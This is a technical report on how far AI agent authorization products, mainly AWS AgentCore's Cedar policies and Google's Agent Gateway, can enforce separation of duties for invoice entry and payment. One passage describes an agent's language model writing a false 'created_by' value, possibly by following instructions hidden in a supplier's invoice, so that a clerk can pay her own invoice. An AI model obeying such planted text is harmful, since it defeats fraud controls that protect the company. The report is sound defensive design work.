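# How far commercial AI agent authorization products enforce separation of duties

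## Separation of duties and the points where an agent's actions are checked

Separation of duties, or segregation of duties, is the rule that no single party may carry out two steps that together would let them commit and hide an error or a fraud. In the usual example, a clerk who can both enter a supplier's invoice and release the money can invent a supplier, enter a bill for goods nobody ordered, and pay it into their own account. If the two steps belong to different people, they would have to collude to commit the same theft. *Separation of Duty in Role-Based Environments* (Simon and Zurko, 1997) gives this as the purpose of the control, because a fraud that needs two people is much more likely to be exposed.

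Companies now use AI agents for work such as accounts payable. These agents are programs built on a language model that carry out tasks by calling tools, such as the functions of an accounting system. An agent with full access to that system can enter an invoice and pay it within seconds. Vendors sell many products that authorize agents' actions. Whether one of them can keep entry and payment separate depends on the type of separation rule and on where the product checks the agent's actions between the user's request and the payment.

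### An accounts-payable case, and why auditors care

The Texas Comptroller of Public Accounts' *Controls Over Expenditure Processing* (2025) reports an audit of 205 state agencies and colleges covering September 2023 to August 2024. In 170 of them, auditors found a total of 669 employees whose access combined conflicting functions. In 23, the same person had actually entered or altered a payment and also approved it. This happened with 667 payments, worth about $150.4 million.

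The two totals are close by coincidence. One is the number of people who could have broken the rule, and the other is the number of payments that broke it. Neither total proves theft, and the auditors did not test whether the agencies had other checks in place. They asked the 23 bodies to verify the payments.

One of the 13 kinds of conflict the audit covered was being able to both enter a payment in the state's accounting system and change a supplier's bank details in a separate system. Somebody with both powers could send a genuine payment to the wrong account, and neither system contains the whole conflict. NIST, the US standards agency, says in its catalogue of security controls (reprinted by the Center for Threat-Informed Defense as *NIST 800-53 AC-5*) that violations can span systems, so an organization has to consider all its systems together. This is awkward for agents because much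 of the work companies want them to do spans several systems.

Auditors ask for the control because false bills are common and frauds often go undetected for months. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a study of 2,402 cases by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, found billing schemes in 21% of cases, with a median loss of $90,000. A typical fraud of any type ran for 12 months before detection. PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the US standard for auditing a company's internal controls over financial reporting, has auditors trace how transactions start, who authorizes them, and how the company processes and records them, to find the points where fraud could occur.

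The corresponding text for the federal government is *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), from the Government Accountability Office (GAO). GAO tells managers to consider separating authority, custody and accounting, which in accounts payable means approving a payment, handling the money and keeping the books. In a review of the Defense Department's service organizations, GAO listed weak separation of duties among the main deficiencies behind audit opinions that were less than clean.

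GAO concedes that separation of duties cannot stop employees who collude. ACFE put the median loss at $324,000 when three or more people took part in a fraud, against $55,000 for a lone perpetrator. A small office may also have too few staff to divide the work. When it does, GAO calls for managers to design alternative controls, and the PCAOB calls for auditors to evaluate whether those controls are effective. A company that runs its payables with one clerk and several agents is arguably still a small office, because agents do not count as staff.

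### Static, session and history-based rules

A static rule limits which permissions one identity may hold, and a product can check it when someone assigns access. The 669 Texas employees broke static rules.

A session rule limits what one identity may activate or do within a single session. For example, it can let a person hold both the clerk and supervisor roles but not use both in the same session.

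Under a history-based rule, whether an action is allowed depends on who did what earlier, usually to the same item. The 667 Texas payments broke such a rule.

Static rules are the easiest to check, but they describe office work poorly. *Some Conundrums Concerning Separation of Duty* (Nash and Poland, 1990) describes a purchasing department where clerks enter invoices, purchasing officers verify them and supervisors authorize payment. In practice, an officer with spare time will enter invoices when there is a backlog, and a supervisor will verify a complicated one, but an officer never verifies an invoice he entered himself. A static rule forbids the harmless help as well as the dangerous practice of verifying one's own invoices. Nash and Poland also expected people to get around rules that stop necessary work, for instance by borrowing passwords during the lunch break.

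Session rules are more flexible, but they let a person create an invoice today, log out, and pay it tomorrow. History-based rules prevent this and still let staff help each other. They require the checker to have a reliable record of past actions.

### One request, from the user to the tool

Suppose Ana, an accounts-payable clerk, tells an agent to enter a supplier's invoice and pay it. A product can intervene at five places.

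The earliest check happens when somebody gives the agent its permissions, before Ana types anything. Identity governance software, which is used to decide, review and record which identities hold which access, can block a combination of permissions that breaks a static rule. It cannot apply a rule about who created the invoice, because the invoice does not exist yet.

Next, the agent needs a token, a credential that it presents with its requests. An identity provider such as Okta issues the token, commonly under OAuth, a standard for giving a program limited access without sharing a password. The token contains claims, which are statements about its holder, such as the user's role. The provider can refuse to issue the token or leave a permission out of it.

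The agent then calls a tool, often over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol that many agents use to discover and call tools. A company can place a gateway between the agent and its tools to block a call before it runs. *AGENTSEC02-BP01 Implement tool authorization*, guidance from Amazon Web Services (AWS), describes a gateway that checks the token and uses a policy engine to allow or deny the request under written rules. The engine evaluates each request as coming from a principal, which may be a person, an agent or a service. AWS writes its rules in Cedar, an open-source authorization language. The engine denies any request that no rule permits, and a rule that forbids a call overrides any rule that permits it. AWS puts the check outside the agent because attackers can manipulate a prompt, while the gateway applies the same rules however the agent arrived at the call.

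If the answer is yes, the gateway contacts the tool with its own credentials, such as an API key. If it logs in with a shared key and passes on nothing about Ana, the accounting system will record the key's owner as the creator of the invoice, which can defeat a later separation rule. AWS lists failing to pass on the user's identity as a common mistake, because every call then runs with the agent's permissions.

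For payments and other actions that are hard to undo, a company can add an approval step. In the version AWS describes, the workflow pauses, sends an approval request, and resumes only after a human responds within a set time. This separates duties only if someone other than Ana responds, because approving her own request merely confirms it.

The last place to check an agent's actions is the business system itself, here the accounting software. It has its own user accounts and usually records who created each invoice. It also receives work that never passes through an agent. If Ana enters an invoice by hand in her browser and later asks an agent to pay it, the gateway handles only the payment. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) states the general principle that the enforcement boundary "determines which operations are visible and which effects can be blocked."

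### Allowlists, scopes and attribute conditions

A tool allowlist names the tools that an agent may call. The list for an invoice-entry agent might include "read supplier" and "create invoice" but omit "release payment". The gateway would then block every attempt by the agent to pay, whoever asked for it. Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents identity access and tool binding* (2026) recommends explicit allowlists for high-impact operations. It also advises customers to "separate duties" by using different roles or tools for reading and writing. This is sensible, but creating an invoice and paying it are both writes, so separating reading from writing doesn't prevent one agent from doing both.

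An OAuth scope is a label in a token that limits what the holder may do. An agent whose token has the scope "invoices:write" but not "payments:release" can enter an invoice, but a system that checks scopes will refuse to let it release the payment. The "invoices:write" scope covers all invoices, whoever created them.

An attribute condition tests facts about the request, such as the user's role, the amount or the time of day. In an AWS example, a clinician may reschedule appointments only for patients in their own panel. In accounts payable, a condition might let supervisors release payments of up to $10,000. *Fine grained tool authorization for AI agents* (2026), a developer's blog post, separates tool availability from conditions such as approval thresholds, time windows and resource ownership.

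Allowlists and scopes can support a static rule by preventing the same agent from holding two particular permissions, but they can't support a history-based rule. An attribute condition might help with a history-based rule if the request includes the history. For example, the policy engine can compare the person releasing a payment with a "created by" field, provided that someone trustworthy filled in the field. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* treats checks on a single call and checks on a recorded history as separate families of methods. Cloud providers' standard access management is a single-call check. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) found that it can restrict categories of tools but does not check whether a call is safe given the reads and writes before it.

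### Four test rules

Products are easier to compare on a fixed case. Ana created invoice 4711, for $18,000, through an agent on Monday, and somebody tries to pay it on Thursday. Four rules apply.

- Rule 1: no identity may hold both "create invoice" and "release payment".
- Rule 2: whoever created an invoice may not release its payment, even days later.
- Rule 3: a payment above $10,000 needs two distinct approvers, neither of them the creator.
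- Rule 4: rule 2 still holds when one person acts through two different agents.

Rule 1 is static, so an organization breaks it as soon as Ana or an agent holds both permissions, even if invoice 4711 never exists.

Rule 2 is history-based and applies "even days later." A product that keeps a history only for the current session could stop Ana from paying the invoice on Monday afternoon but let her pay it on Thursday. None of the four rules is a session rule, but a product that enforces session rules can still cover part of rule 2 and should get credit for that part only.

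Rule 3 applies because $18,000 is over the limit. Two approvals from the same supervisor count as one, and Ana's own approval does not count, so at least three people must take part. The idea is older than agents. Nash and Poland described the Racal-Guardata RGL250, a hand-held device that banks used to authenticate payment instructions. It produced a code only after an officer from a "Green" team and an officer from a "Yellow" team had both approved. Several thousand were in use, and auditors accepted them. The device would still fail rule 3, because the clerk who typed in the instruction did not have to log in, so the device could not detect whether one of the approvers was also the creator.

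Rule 4 deals with a problem that agents make much worse. Say Ana uses an invoice agent on Monday and a payment agent on Thursday, each with its own identity, allowlist and token. A checker that compares agent identities finds two different principals and lets the payment through, although one person was behind both steps. The company may also satisfy rule 1 on paper, if Ana holds neither permission in her own name. Simon and Zurko had already argued that duties must be separated between users, not just principals, and suggested grouping each user's principals. With agents, that works only if the request identifies the person behind it. In the cloud systems that *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* examined, the final service receives the agent's identity but not the scope the human delegated to the agent.

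### Four grades

A product can do well on rule 1 without supporting rule 2 at all, so each product needs a separate grade for each rule.

- Enforced by a documented feature: the vendor's public documentation describes a feature that blocks the forbidden step and explains how to set it up.
- Possible if the customer supplies the history: the product can apply the rule, but the customer has to record who did what and pass that record in with the request.
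- Announced without a documented mechanism: the vendor says that the product separates duties, and its public documentation does not explain how.
- No support found: a search of the public documents turned up neither a feature nor an announcement.

"Enforced" here means that a step that would violate separation of duties fails. GAO distinguishes preventive controls, which act before an unwanted event, from detective controls, which discover it afterwards. The Texas report was a detective control because it found 667 payments that the agencies had already processed. Logs that would let an auditor find the same problem in an agent's work are useful, but they are not enough for the top grade.

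When the customer supplies the history, the check is only as reliable as that history. If the agent can write to the "created by" field, the rule provides very little protection.

The grade "No support found" is based on public documents available on a given date. The product may still be able to enforce the rule, because the vendor may document the feature only for paying customers or may release it the following month.

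Even the top grade also represents limited evidence. The PCAOB ranks an auditor's evidence from weakest to strongest: asking people, observing, inspecting documents, and performing the control again. Asking alone is never enough. A vendor's announcement is roughly equivalent to an answer an auditor gets by asking, and product documentation is at best a document to inspect. Performing the control again would require running invoice 4711 through the product and confirming that the payment fails.

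## What a checker must know to enforce each kind of rule

A list of who holds which permission is enough to check rule 1, but the other three test rules need a record of past actions. Most of the theory on what that record must contain is much older than AI agents. It is useful for judging the products because it doesn't depend on how vendors describe them.

### Limits on roles

The formal definitions start from role-based access control (RBAC), in which an administrator gives permissions to roles, such as "invoice clerk", and assigns the roles to users. A user then opens a session and activates some of those roles. ANSI's *Role Based Access Control* (2004), the US standard also known as INCITS 359, adds two optional constraints to this model, one static and one dynamic. Each takes a set of roles, rs, and a number, n, of at least 2.

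Under the static constraint, no user may hold n or more of the roles in rs. In simplified notation, where roles(u) means the roles that user u holds:

for every user u: |roles(u) ∩ rs| < n

If an organization forbids anyone to hold three of the four roles in its purchasing function, rs has four members and n is 3. For rule 1, rs would contain "invoice creator" and "payment releaser", and n would be 2. Because the formula counts roles rather than permissions, an administrator can satisfy it and still break rule 1 by creating a single "accounts-payable agent" role that can both create invoices and pay them.

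The dynamic constraint puts the same limit on the roles active in a session:

for every session s: |active(s) ∩ rs| < n

ANSI's example is a shop employee who is both a cashier and a cashier supervisor. The supervisor can acknowledge corrections to a cashier's open cash drawer, so the employee has to drop the cashier role, which forces the drawer to close, before acting as supervisor.

If Ana creates invoice 4711 on Monday with only the "invoice creator" role active, then pays it on Thursday in a new session with only "payment releaser" active, the count is 1 each time and she hasn't broken the constraint. The standard's prose mentions limits "within or across" a user's sessions, but the formula tests one session at a time, with no term for earlier ones. Ana could also do both steps in one session by switching roles in between. Switching is safe for the cashier because it closes the drawer,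 but an invoice can still be paid after its creator switches roles.

Static constraints have a similar gap. *Multi-session Separation of Duties (MSoD) for RBAC* (Chadwick, Xu and colleagues) describes a bank where nobody may be a teller and an auditor at the same time. A teller promoted to auditor before the annual audit can audit their own work without ever holding both roles at once. An agent that receives each permission only for the current task would pass a static check in the same way.

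ANSI defines a user as a human being. It mentions "intelligent autonomous agents" only as a possible extension, which it leaves out for simplicity.

### Keeping the history with the item

Sandhu (1988), in *Transaction control expressions for separation of duties*, proposed attaching to each record an expression that lists the steps allowed on it. As people carry out the steps, the expression turns into a history. Sandhu (1990), in *Separation of Duties in Computerized Information Systems*, explained the idea by comparison with paper. A paper form carries its own history in the signatures on it, while a database usually keeps that history somewhere else, in an audit trail. The expression for a check voucher is:

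prepare · clerk; approve · supervisor; issue · clerk

When Tom prepares the voucher, the first term becomes "prepare · Tom". Dick then approves it. If Tom tries to issue the check, the system refuses because three different people must carry out the three steps. Harry, another clerk, can issue it. Tom can still issue checks on vouchers that other people prepared.

A voucher goes through a dozen steps at most, so its whole history fits in the record. An account may have hundreds of debits, so for accounts Sandhu kept only one-off events, such as who opened them. This record is enough to stop Dick from approving checks on an account he opened. The Texas conflict between changing a supplier's bank details and entering a payment is harder to enforce, because bank details can change many times and Sandhu's shortened history leaves out repeated steps.

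Sandhu also considered programs that make the decisions themselves. Sandhu wanted separate programs to prepare, approve and issue the check, although some people had argued that a single program might as well do all three, and a rule that no one programmer could modify all of them. None of the four test rules covers who can modify the programs, but somebody who writes the instructions for both an invoice agent and a payment agent has much the same power as a programmer who can modify all three.

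By 1997 the literature described several kinds of separation. Simon and Zurko distinguished them using the example of a purchase order that one person creates and another approves, and added history-based separation as the most flexible kind. The table applies their categories to Ana, with creating and paying an invoice as the whole task.

| Kind of separation | What it forbids | Effect on Ana |
|---|---|---|
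| Static | Ever holding both roles | She can create invoices or pay them, never both |
| Simple dynamic | Having both roles active at once | She can pay invoice 4711 after leaving the creator role |
| Object-based | Acting twice on the same item | She can't pay invoice 4711, but she can't correct a typo in it either |
| Operational | Holding roles that together cover the whole task | She can't pay anyone's invoices if she can create them |
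| History-based | Performing the whole task on the same item | She can't pay invoice 4711, but she can pay invoices that others created |

Simon and Zurko's rules can also require actions to happen in a certain order. For example, approval of a purchase must come after its creation, but two approvals can come in either order. Rule 3 needs both features. Simon and Zurko pictured the history as a three-dimensional grid of yes-or-no entries showing which principal performed which action on which target.

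Taken literally, their definition of history-based separation is looser than rule 2. It forbids one person to perform *all* the steps of a task, so if the task also included verification, Ana could create an invoice and pay it as long as someone else verified it. Chadwick and colleagues avoid this with a limit like ANSI's. They replace the session with a "business context", which can be one run of a business process, such as the handling of invoice 4711. In the same simplified notation, ps is a list of actions and done(u, b) is what user u has done in context b:

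for every user u and context b: |done(u, b) ∩ ps| < m

For rule 2, ps contains "create" and "release", and m is 2. Listing an action twice stops anyone from repeating it. Chadwick and colleagues use this in a tax-refund example to prevent a manager from voting twice on the same refund. For rule 3, the list "create, approve, approve", with m again 2, would require the approvers to be different from each other and from the creator. The company would still need a separate condition that holds the payment until it has two approvals.

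### What a run-time monitor can enforce

A gateway watches actions and blocks some of them, but this method cannot enforce every policy. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider proved that mechanisms that monitor a system's steps and stop it just before a violation can enforce only safety properties. These are rules that some "bad thing" never happens. Whether a run of the system breaks such a rule must depend on that run alone, not on other possible runs. A violation must show up after a finite number of steps, and nothing that happens later may repair it. "Every invoice eventually gets paid" is not a safety property, because an invoice that is unpaid today could still be paid tomorrow.

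Schneider's example of an enforceable policy is that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor has two states, "no file read" and "file read". Reading a file moves the monitor to "file read", which has no transition for sending a message, so an attempt to send one stops the program.

Rule 2 has the same form. For each combination of a person and an invoice, the monitor starts in the state "has not created". It moves to "has created" when that person creates that invoice, and from then on it has no transition for the same person releasing the payment. If Ana created invoice 4711 and pays it on Thursday, the violation happens at that step and no later event can undo it, so rule 2 is a safety property. Rule 3 is also a safety property, violated by any payment above $10,000 without earlier approvals from two different people, neither of whom is the creator.

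A monitor can enforce a rule only if the rule is a safety property, but not every safety property is enforceable. Schneider also assumed that the monitor can stop the system, that its input is complete and correct, and that the system cannot tamper with its memory. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) refined the first of these assumptions by distinguishing actions that a monitor can block from actions that it can only observe. In one of the paper's examples, logins are banned for three time units after a failure. The monitor can't prevent the failure or stop the clock, but it can enforce the ban by blocking logins.

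A gateway can also enforce rule 2 if it receives a record that Ana created the invoice and can block the payment. It doesn't have to control how she created the invoice. Rule 1 is a poor fit for a gateway because, according to Basin and colleagues, most subsystems can observe but not control the assignment of roles and permissions.

### Two histories that look the same

According to Basin and colleagues, a checker can use at most the requested action and the full sequence of actions before it. Many checkers receive the request and only part of that history, or none of it, and their answer depends solely on what they receive.

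Suppose two full histories leave a checker with the same information, but the rule requires allowing a payment after one history and denying it after the other. The checker will give the same answer both times, so it will either allow a forbidden payment or block a legitimate one. Writing better rules doesn't help, because the checker would still have no information to distinguish the two cases.

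Invoice 4711 was created on Monday, and two supervisors have approved it. On Thursday, Ana asks to release the payment. Under rule 2, the checker should deny her request if she created the invoice and allow it if her colleague Ben did.

A checker with no history receives Ana's name, the action, the invoice number and the amount, which are the same whether or not she created the invoice. It can either block her from paying any invoice or let her pay her own. Blocking her from paying any invoice turns rule 2 into something like rule 1 and brings back the rigidity that Nash and Poland objected to. Including the creator's name in the request would distinguish the two cases, but the product would then get only the grade "possible if the customer supplies the history".

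A checker that keeps a separate history for each session has the same problem once Monday's session ends. Ana's Thursday session starts with an empty history whether she or Ben created the invoice, so the checker can't tell which of them did. A company could keep one session open from Monday to Thursday, but it would have to do that for every unpaid invoice.

A permanent history for each principal works for rule 2 if the principal is Ana herself, because her history shows on Thursday that she created invoice 4711. If the principal is an agent, the outcome depends on how the company has set up its agents. With separate agents for invoices and payments, the payment agent's history contains no creation of invoice 4711 in either case, which is the failure that rule 4 tests for. If the whole department shares one agent, that agent's history shows that it created the invoice, whether Ana or Ben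 gave the instruction. The checker then stops everybody from paying invoice 4711 through that agent, including people who had nothing to do with the invoice.

A checker that keeps a separate history for each principal cannot enforce Rule 3, even when every principal is a person. Each supervisor's approval is recorded only in that supervisor's history, so the history of the person releasing the payment is the same whether one or two supervisors approved the invoice. A history confined to one session and one principal, as in AWS's policy sessions, has both limits.

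### Five requirements

To enforce rules 2, 3 and 4 without blocking legitimate work, a checker therefore needs:

1. The identity of the person behind each agent, so that Ana's two agents count as one party.
2. An identifier for the item. Without the invoice number, a history in which Ana created invoice 4711 looks the same as one in which she created 4712.
3. A history shared across sessions and principals.
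4. Retention of that history for as long as the business process lasts.
5. Sight of every channel through which somebody can create or pay an invoice.

Identity is probably the hardest of these to guarantee. Simon and Zurko's authorization system, Adage, could not verify that it had grouped all of a user's principals together, so administrators had to ensure this outside the system. Chadwick and colleagues required the user's ID in every request, although ordinary RBAC can work with roles alone. They conceded that their method fails if a person uses one ID as a clerk and an unlinked ID as an auditor.

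In Chadwick and colleagues' system, a policy can name the first and last steps of a process, and the system deletes the history after the last step. Deleting records too early leaves the checker with no history, while keeping them too long reduces performance but not security. For invoice 4711 the last step is Thursday's payment, but for the bank's tellers it is the annual audit, which may be many months away.

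The requirement about channels follows from Schneider's warning about the file-reading example. There may be many ways to send a message, "some obvious and others buried deep", and the policy works only if its author has identified them all. For invoices, the checker must receive a record of every invoice created and be able to block every payment. If Ana enters the invoice in her browser, the gateway needs the creator's name from the accounting system, and only the accounting system can refuse a payment she makes in the browser.

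### How XACML supplied the missing history

XACML is a policy language from the standards body OASIS. Its policy decision point, equivalent to a policy engine, evaluates each request. Its policy enforcement point, which for agents would be the gateway, asks for the decision and carries it out. OASIS's *XACML v3.0 Separation of Duties Version 1.0* (2024) describes the language as "essentially stateless". The document rejects using a session in place of history, because the session would have to cover every step of a task, which could take weeks.

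The profile uses obligations instead. An obligation is an instruction that comes back with the decision and that the enforcement point must carry out. In the accounts-payable case, it would work like this:

1. On Monday, Ana asks to create invoice 4711. The policy engine permits it and returns an "add-history" obligation.
2. The enforcement point stores a record of Ana's name, the action and the invoice number. If the obligation is invalid, for example because it lacks the item's identifier, the enforcement point must deny access.
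3. On Thursday, Ana asks to release the payment. The enforcement point must attach every active record for invoice 4711 to the request.
4. The policy engine finds Ana's name in the creation record and denies the payment.
5. Once someone else has paid the invoice, an "end-history" obligation tells the enforcement point that it can discard the records.

The policy engine remains stateless. The history belongs to the item, so it survives the end of a session and can include actions by several people, as rule 3 requires. A policy can set a time limit, after which the enforcement point may discard the records of an unfinished process. If the limit is too short, Ana could pay her own invoice after it passes, unless the policy also blocks payment when the creation record is missing. The OASIS purchase-order example includes a similar safeguard, under which nobody can approve an order without a record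 that someone raised it.

Such policies are long. OASIS's purchase-order policy has six rules, and only one compares the approver with the person who raised the order. Alm and Wolf (2009), in *The Definition of The OPL Access Control Policy Language*, had already criticized XACML for requiring long, low-level constructs that invite mistakes. OASIS suggests software could generate most of such a policy from a short description of the steps and who may not combine them.

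The profile leaves several of the five requirements to the implementer. Every history record must identify the item, but OASIS only recommends that it also identify the user and the action. If two enforcement points handle the same invoices and can't share records, each has an incomplete history. OASIS proposes an intermediary to store the records for both, but leaves it to others to build one. An invoice that Ana enters through a channel with no enforcement point produces no record.

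The profile also does not detect when two accounts belong to the same person. OASIS advises companies to prevent people from obtaining several accounts, or to record a permanent identifier such as an employee number and deny any request that lacks one. An agent has no employee number, so its requests would have to include Ana's.

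## Gateways and cloud platforms that judge each tool call on its own

The XACML profile combines a stateless policy engine with an enforcement point that stores the history. Most products that companies now put in front of their agents' tools have only the stateless part. They check each call against written rules, allow or block it, and keep no record of who did what for use in later decisions.

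AWS documents this kind of check in detail for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, its platform for running agents. The platform's gateway has a feature named Policy. AWS released it in preview on December 2, 2025 (*Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now includes Policy (preview), Evaluations (preview) and more*, 2025) and made it generally available in thirteen regions on March 3, 2026 (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026).

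Customers of that version wrote their rules in Cedar. AWS has since added Dogwood, a language that extends Cedar with conditions on earlier events in the same session. According to AWS's *Policy authoring guide*, plain Cedar cannot express such conditions, but existing Cedar policies work unchanged.

### What goes into a Cedar request

When Ana's agent calls a tool, the gateway receives her token and the tool call, and combines them into one request for the policy engine. AWS's *Policy Overview* explains where each part comes from. Applied to Ana's attempt to pay invoice 4711, the request looks like this:

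| Part of the request | Where it comes from | Ana's payment |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | The token's "sub" claim, which identifies the caller | Ana's user ID |
| Tags on the principal | The token's claims | Role: clerk |
| Action | The name of the tool | Release payment |
| Resource | The gateway that received the call | The finance gateway |
| Context | The tool's arguments | Invoice 4711, $18,000 |

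A plain Cedar policy can test very little beyond these items and the current time. AWS's *Schema constraints* rules out new object types, so a customer can't define an "invoice" with a creator and refer to it in a policy.

The table applies to gateways that accept OAuth tokens. A gateway can also authenticate callers through IAM, AWS's own identity system. The principal is then the caller's IAM identifier and has no tags, so a rule can only match patterns in the identifier. If Ana and Ben both use an agent that signs in under its own IAM identity, no rule can distinguish Ana's requests from Ben's.

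### A payment policy, line by line

This policy lets supervisors release payments of up to $10,000. It has the same structure as AWS's refund examples, with shortened names:

```
permit (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"ReleasePayment",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"finance-gateway"
)
when {
  principal.hasTag("role") &&
  principal.getTag("role") == "supervisor" &&
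  context.input.amount <= 10000
};
```

The first word is the policy's effect, either "permit" or "forbid". The next three lines limit the policy to callers with an OAuth token, to the tool that releases payments, and to one gateway. The three conditions after "when" must all be true: the token contains a role, the role is "supervisor", and the amount in the tool call is no more than 10,000.

AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* describes a refund limit of "$500 or less", but its example policy tests whether the amount is less than 500, so it would refuse a refund of exactly $500.

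If a supervisor tries to pay invoice 4711, the last condition fails because the amount is $18,000. The policy therefore doesn't apply, and the engine blocks the call because no other policy permits it.

The engine blocks calls only in "enforce" mode. It also has a log-only mode for testing that records decisions without acting on them. A company that leaves the engine in log-only mode has at best a detective control.

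### How far Cedar gets with the four test rules

Cedar comes close to rule 1. A customer can permit clerks to use the tool that creates invoices and supervisors to use the tool that releases payments, and then add a safeguard:

```
forbid (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"ReleasePayment",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"finance-gateway"
)
when {
  principal.hasTag("scope") &&
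  principal.getTag("scope") like "*invoices:write*"
};
```

This policy blocks a payment whenever the caller's token also carries the scope for writing invoices, and permit policies added later cannot override it. But it checks only one token at a time. If the identity provider issues Ana a token for invoices on Monday and a token for payments on Thursday, both of her requests pass. The policy limits what she can do with a token but not which permissions she holds, so it meets only part of rule 1.

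AWS also checks the policies themselves. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes software that turns policies into mathematical formulas to find logical errors, such as a policy that allows everything, a policy that can never allow anything, or a forbid policy that cancels out a permit policy. Two policies that let Ana create invoices and pay them contain no such error, and none of the checks AWS describes detects when one person has two conflicting permissions.

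Cedar cannot enforce Rule 2 by itself. It always gives identical requests the same decision, whatever the state of the system, and AWS presents this as an advantage. It makes the policies predictable and easy to analyze, but it also means that Ana gets the same answer about invoice 4711 whether she or Ben created it.

For rule 3, a policy can refuse payments above $10,000 or reserve them for supervisors. It can't check that two different people have approved such a payment, because approvals are past events too.

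Rule 4 depends on whose identity is in the token. One of AWS's example refund policies names a user called "John", while another names "refund-agent". A rule can at least recognize Ana if both of her agents present tokens that identify her, but not if the tokens identify only the agents.

### Who fills in the "created by" field

If the payment tool takes an argument called "created_by", a forbid policy could block the payment when that argument matches the username in the token, which looks like rule 2.

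This check can fail because the agent's language model writes the tool's arguments. AWS contrasts these with claims in the token, which the model can't manipulate. If the model enters "Ben", because it guessed or followed instructions hidden in the supplier's invoice, Cedar will apply the rule correctly to a false value and let Ana pay her own invoice.

The model also writes the amount, but that is less of a problem. If the model understates the amount to stay under the limit, a tool that pays the stated amount will pay out less. A false "created_by" value doesn't change the payment, because the accounting system doesn't need that field to pay.

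It is more practical to look up an invoice's creator at the time of the payment, either in the accounting system or in a record that the customer keeps, than to put the creator's name in the token. An identity provider can add trusted facts to the tokens it signs, and in one example AWS adds the user's department. That works because a person's department rarely changes. But the creator's name is a fact about each invoice, so Ana's token would have to list every unpaid invoice she had created, and she would need a new token after each one.

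### Interceptors and the customer's own history

AgentCore customers can put such a lookup in an interceptor, a function they write and run on Lambda, AWS's service for running code on demand. AWS's *Types of interceptors* describes request interceptors, which run before the gateway calls the tool, and response interceptors, which run before the gateway answers the agent.

The request interceptor receives the body of the call and, if the customer turns on a setting, the headers, which can include the caller's token and a session ID. It can rewrite the request or return its own answer, which the gateway sends back immediately.

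The order of the checks matters. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026), a repost of an AWS article, explains that the request interceptor runs before the Cedar policies, so it can add facts for the policies to test. A customer could build rule 2 from these parts:

1. On Monday, Ana's agent calls the tool that creates invoices, and the accounting system answers with the number 4711. The response interceptor receives both the original request and the answer. It stores Ana's ID, the action and the invoice number in a database.
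2. On Thursday, her agent asks to pay invoice 4711. The request interceptor looks up the invoice and writes Ana's ID into the "created_by" argument, replacing whatever the model put there.
3. The policy engine finds that the creator and the caller are the same person and blocks the payment.

The payment tool has to declare "created_by" as an argument, because AgentCore derives the fields a policy can use from the tools' descriptions. The interceptor could instead refuse the payment directly, but the rule would then be in program code, which an auditor will find harder to read than a Cedar policy.

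Vendors already use interceptors for parts of this. The access-management company Teleport notes that the gateway validates the token and then drops it, so the tool doesn't receive the caller's identity. Teleport's interceptor copies the identity claims into the tool's arguments. Duo, an identity provider, has an interceptor that extracts the user's token on every tool call. Nirmata's *Policy driven authorization for AI agents with Kyverno and AWS AgentCore* (2026) describes an interceptor that sends each call through a separate policy check, and AWS shows one that fetches the password a tool needs. All four interceptors work on the current call, and customers would have to add the database of past actions themselves.

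The customer is then responsible for the history being right. AWS runs the function and uses its output, and has no way of knowing whether Ana really created invoice 4711. Some of the documented behavior would catch out a careless programmer:

- With streaming turned on, the response interceptor can run several times for one call. A tool may first ask the user to confirm and return its result later. Code that writes a record on the first run would list Ana as the creator of an invoice she might still cancel.
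- For MCP tools, the response interceptor runs even when the request interceptor has already refused the call. Code that ignores this could record a blocked action as a completed one.

A crash can also leave the database without a record of who created the invoice. If the interceptor fails after the accounting system creates the invoice but before writing to the database, Ana can pay it on Thursday unless the policy also denies payment for any invoice without a known creator. The record is also missing if she entered the invoice in her browser. Looking up the creator in the accounting system avoids both problems, as long as that system recorded Ana's name rather than a shared account's.

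AgentCore with Cedar therefore gets the grade "possible if the customer supplies the history" for rule 2. It gets the same grade for rule 3 if the database also holds approvals, and for rule 4 if every agent's token identifies the person behind the agent. An auditor would have to test the function and the database as well as the policy.

### Counting calls and recording who did what

Some gateways do keep a running count between calls. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action*, another repost from AWS, describes limits on how many tokens (here, units of text that a model processes) and calls an agent may use through AgentCore's gateway. These limits are meant to control costs, for example when an agent gets stuck retrying the same step. Strands Agents' *Cedar Authorization*, part of an open-source toolkit for building agents, passes Cedar a count of calls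 along with the hour and the user's role. A rule can use such a count to stop an agent after its tenth payment.

These counts don't provide the history that rule 2 needs, which is a record of who took each action and on which item. Suppose Ana created invoice 4711 and Ben created invoice 4712. Each of them has created one invoice, and the counts would be the same if Ana had created 4712 and Ben had created 4711. But Ana may pay invoice 4711 only in the second case.

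A rate limiter would enforce rule 2 if it counted creating and paying together, for each combination of person and invoice, and didn't reset before the invoice was closed. The limit that Chadwick and colleagues proposed is also a count, kept separately for each person and each business process until the process ends. But rate limiters normally reset after a short time and usually keep a count for each caller. The examples in agentgateway's *CEL expressions* count by an organization named in a request header and by whether the user has logged in.

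### Google Cloud's agent identities and gateway

Google's equivalent is Agent Gateway, which identifies each agent through Google's Agent Identity service. Mitchell (2026), in *Google Cloud expands Gemini enterprise agent controls*, reported on July 30 that both were generally available. The gateway's rules, called Access policies, became generally available on August 31, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*.

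Google Cloud's *IAM Access policies overview* lists every attribute that a rule can use. The principal is an agent, and the other attributes describe the destination: the MCP server, the method, the tool's name, and hints such as whether the tool only reads data or can destroy it. For destinations outside Google's registry of approved agents and tools, a rule can use the host, path and HTTP method. A deny rule overrides an allow rule.

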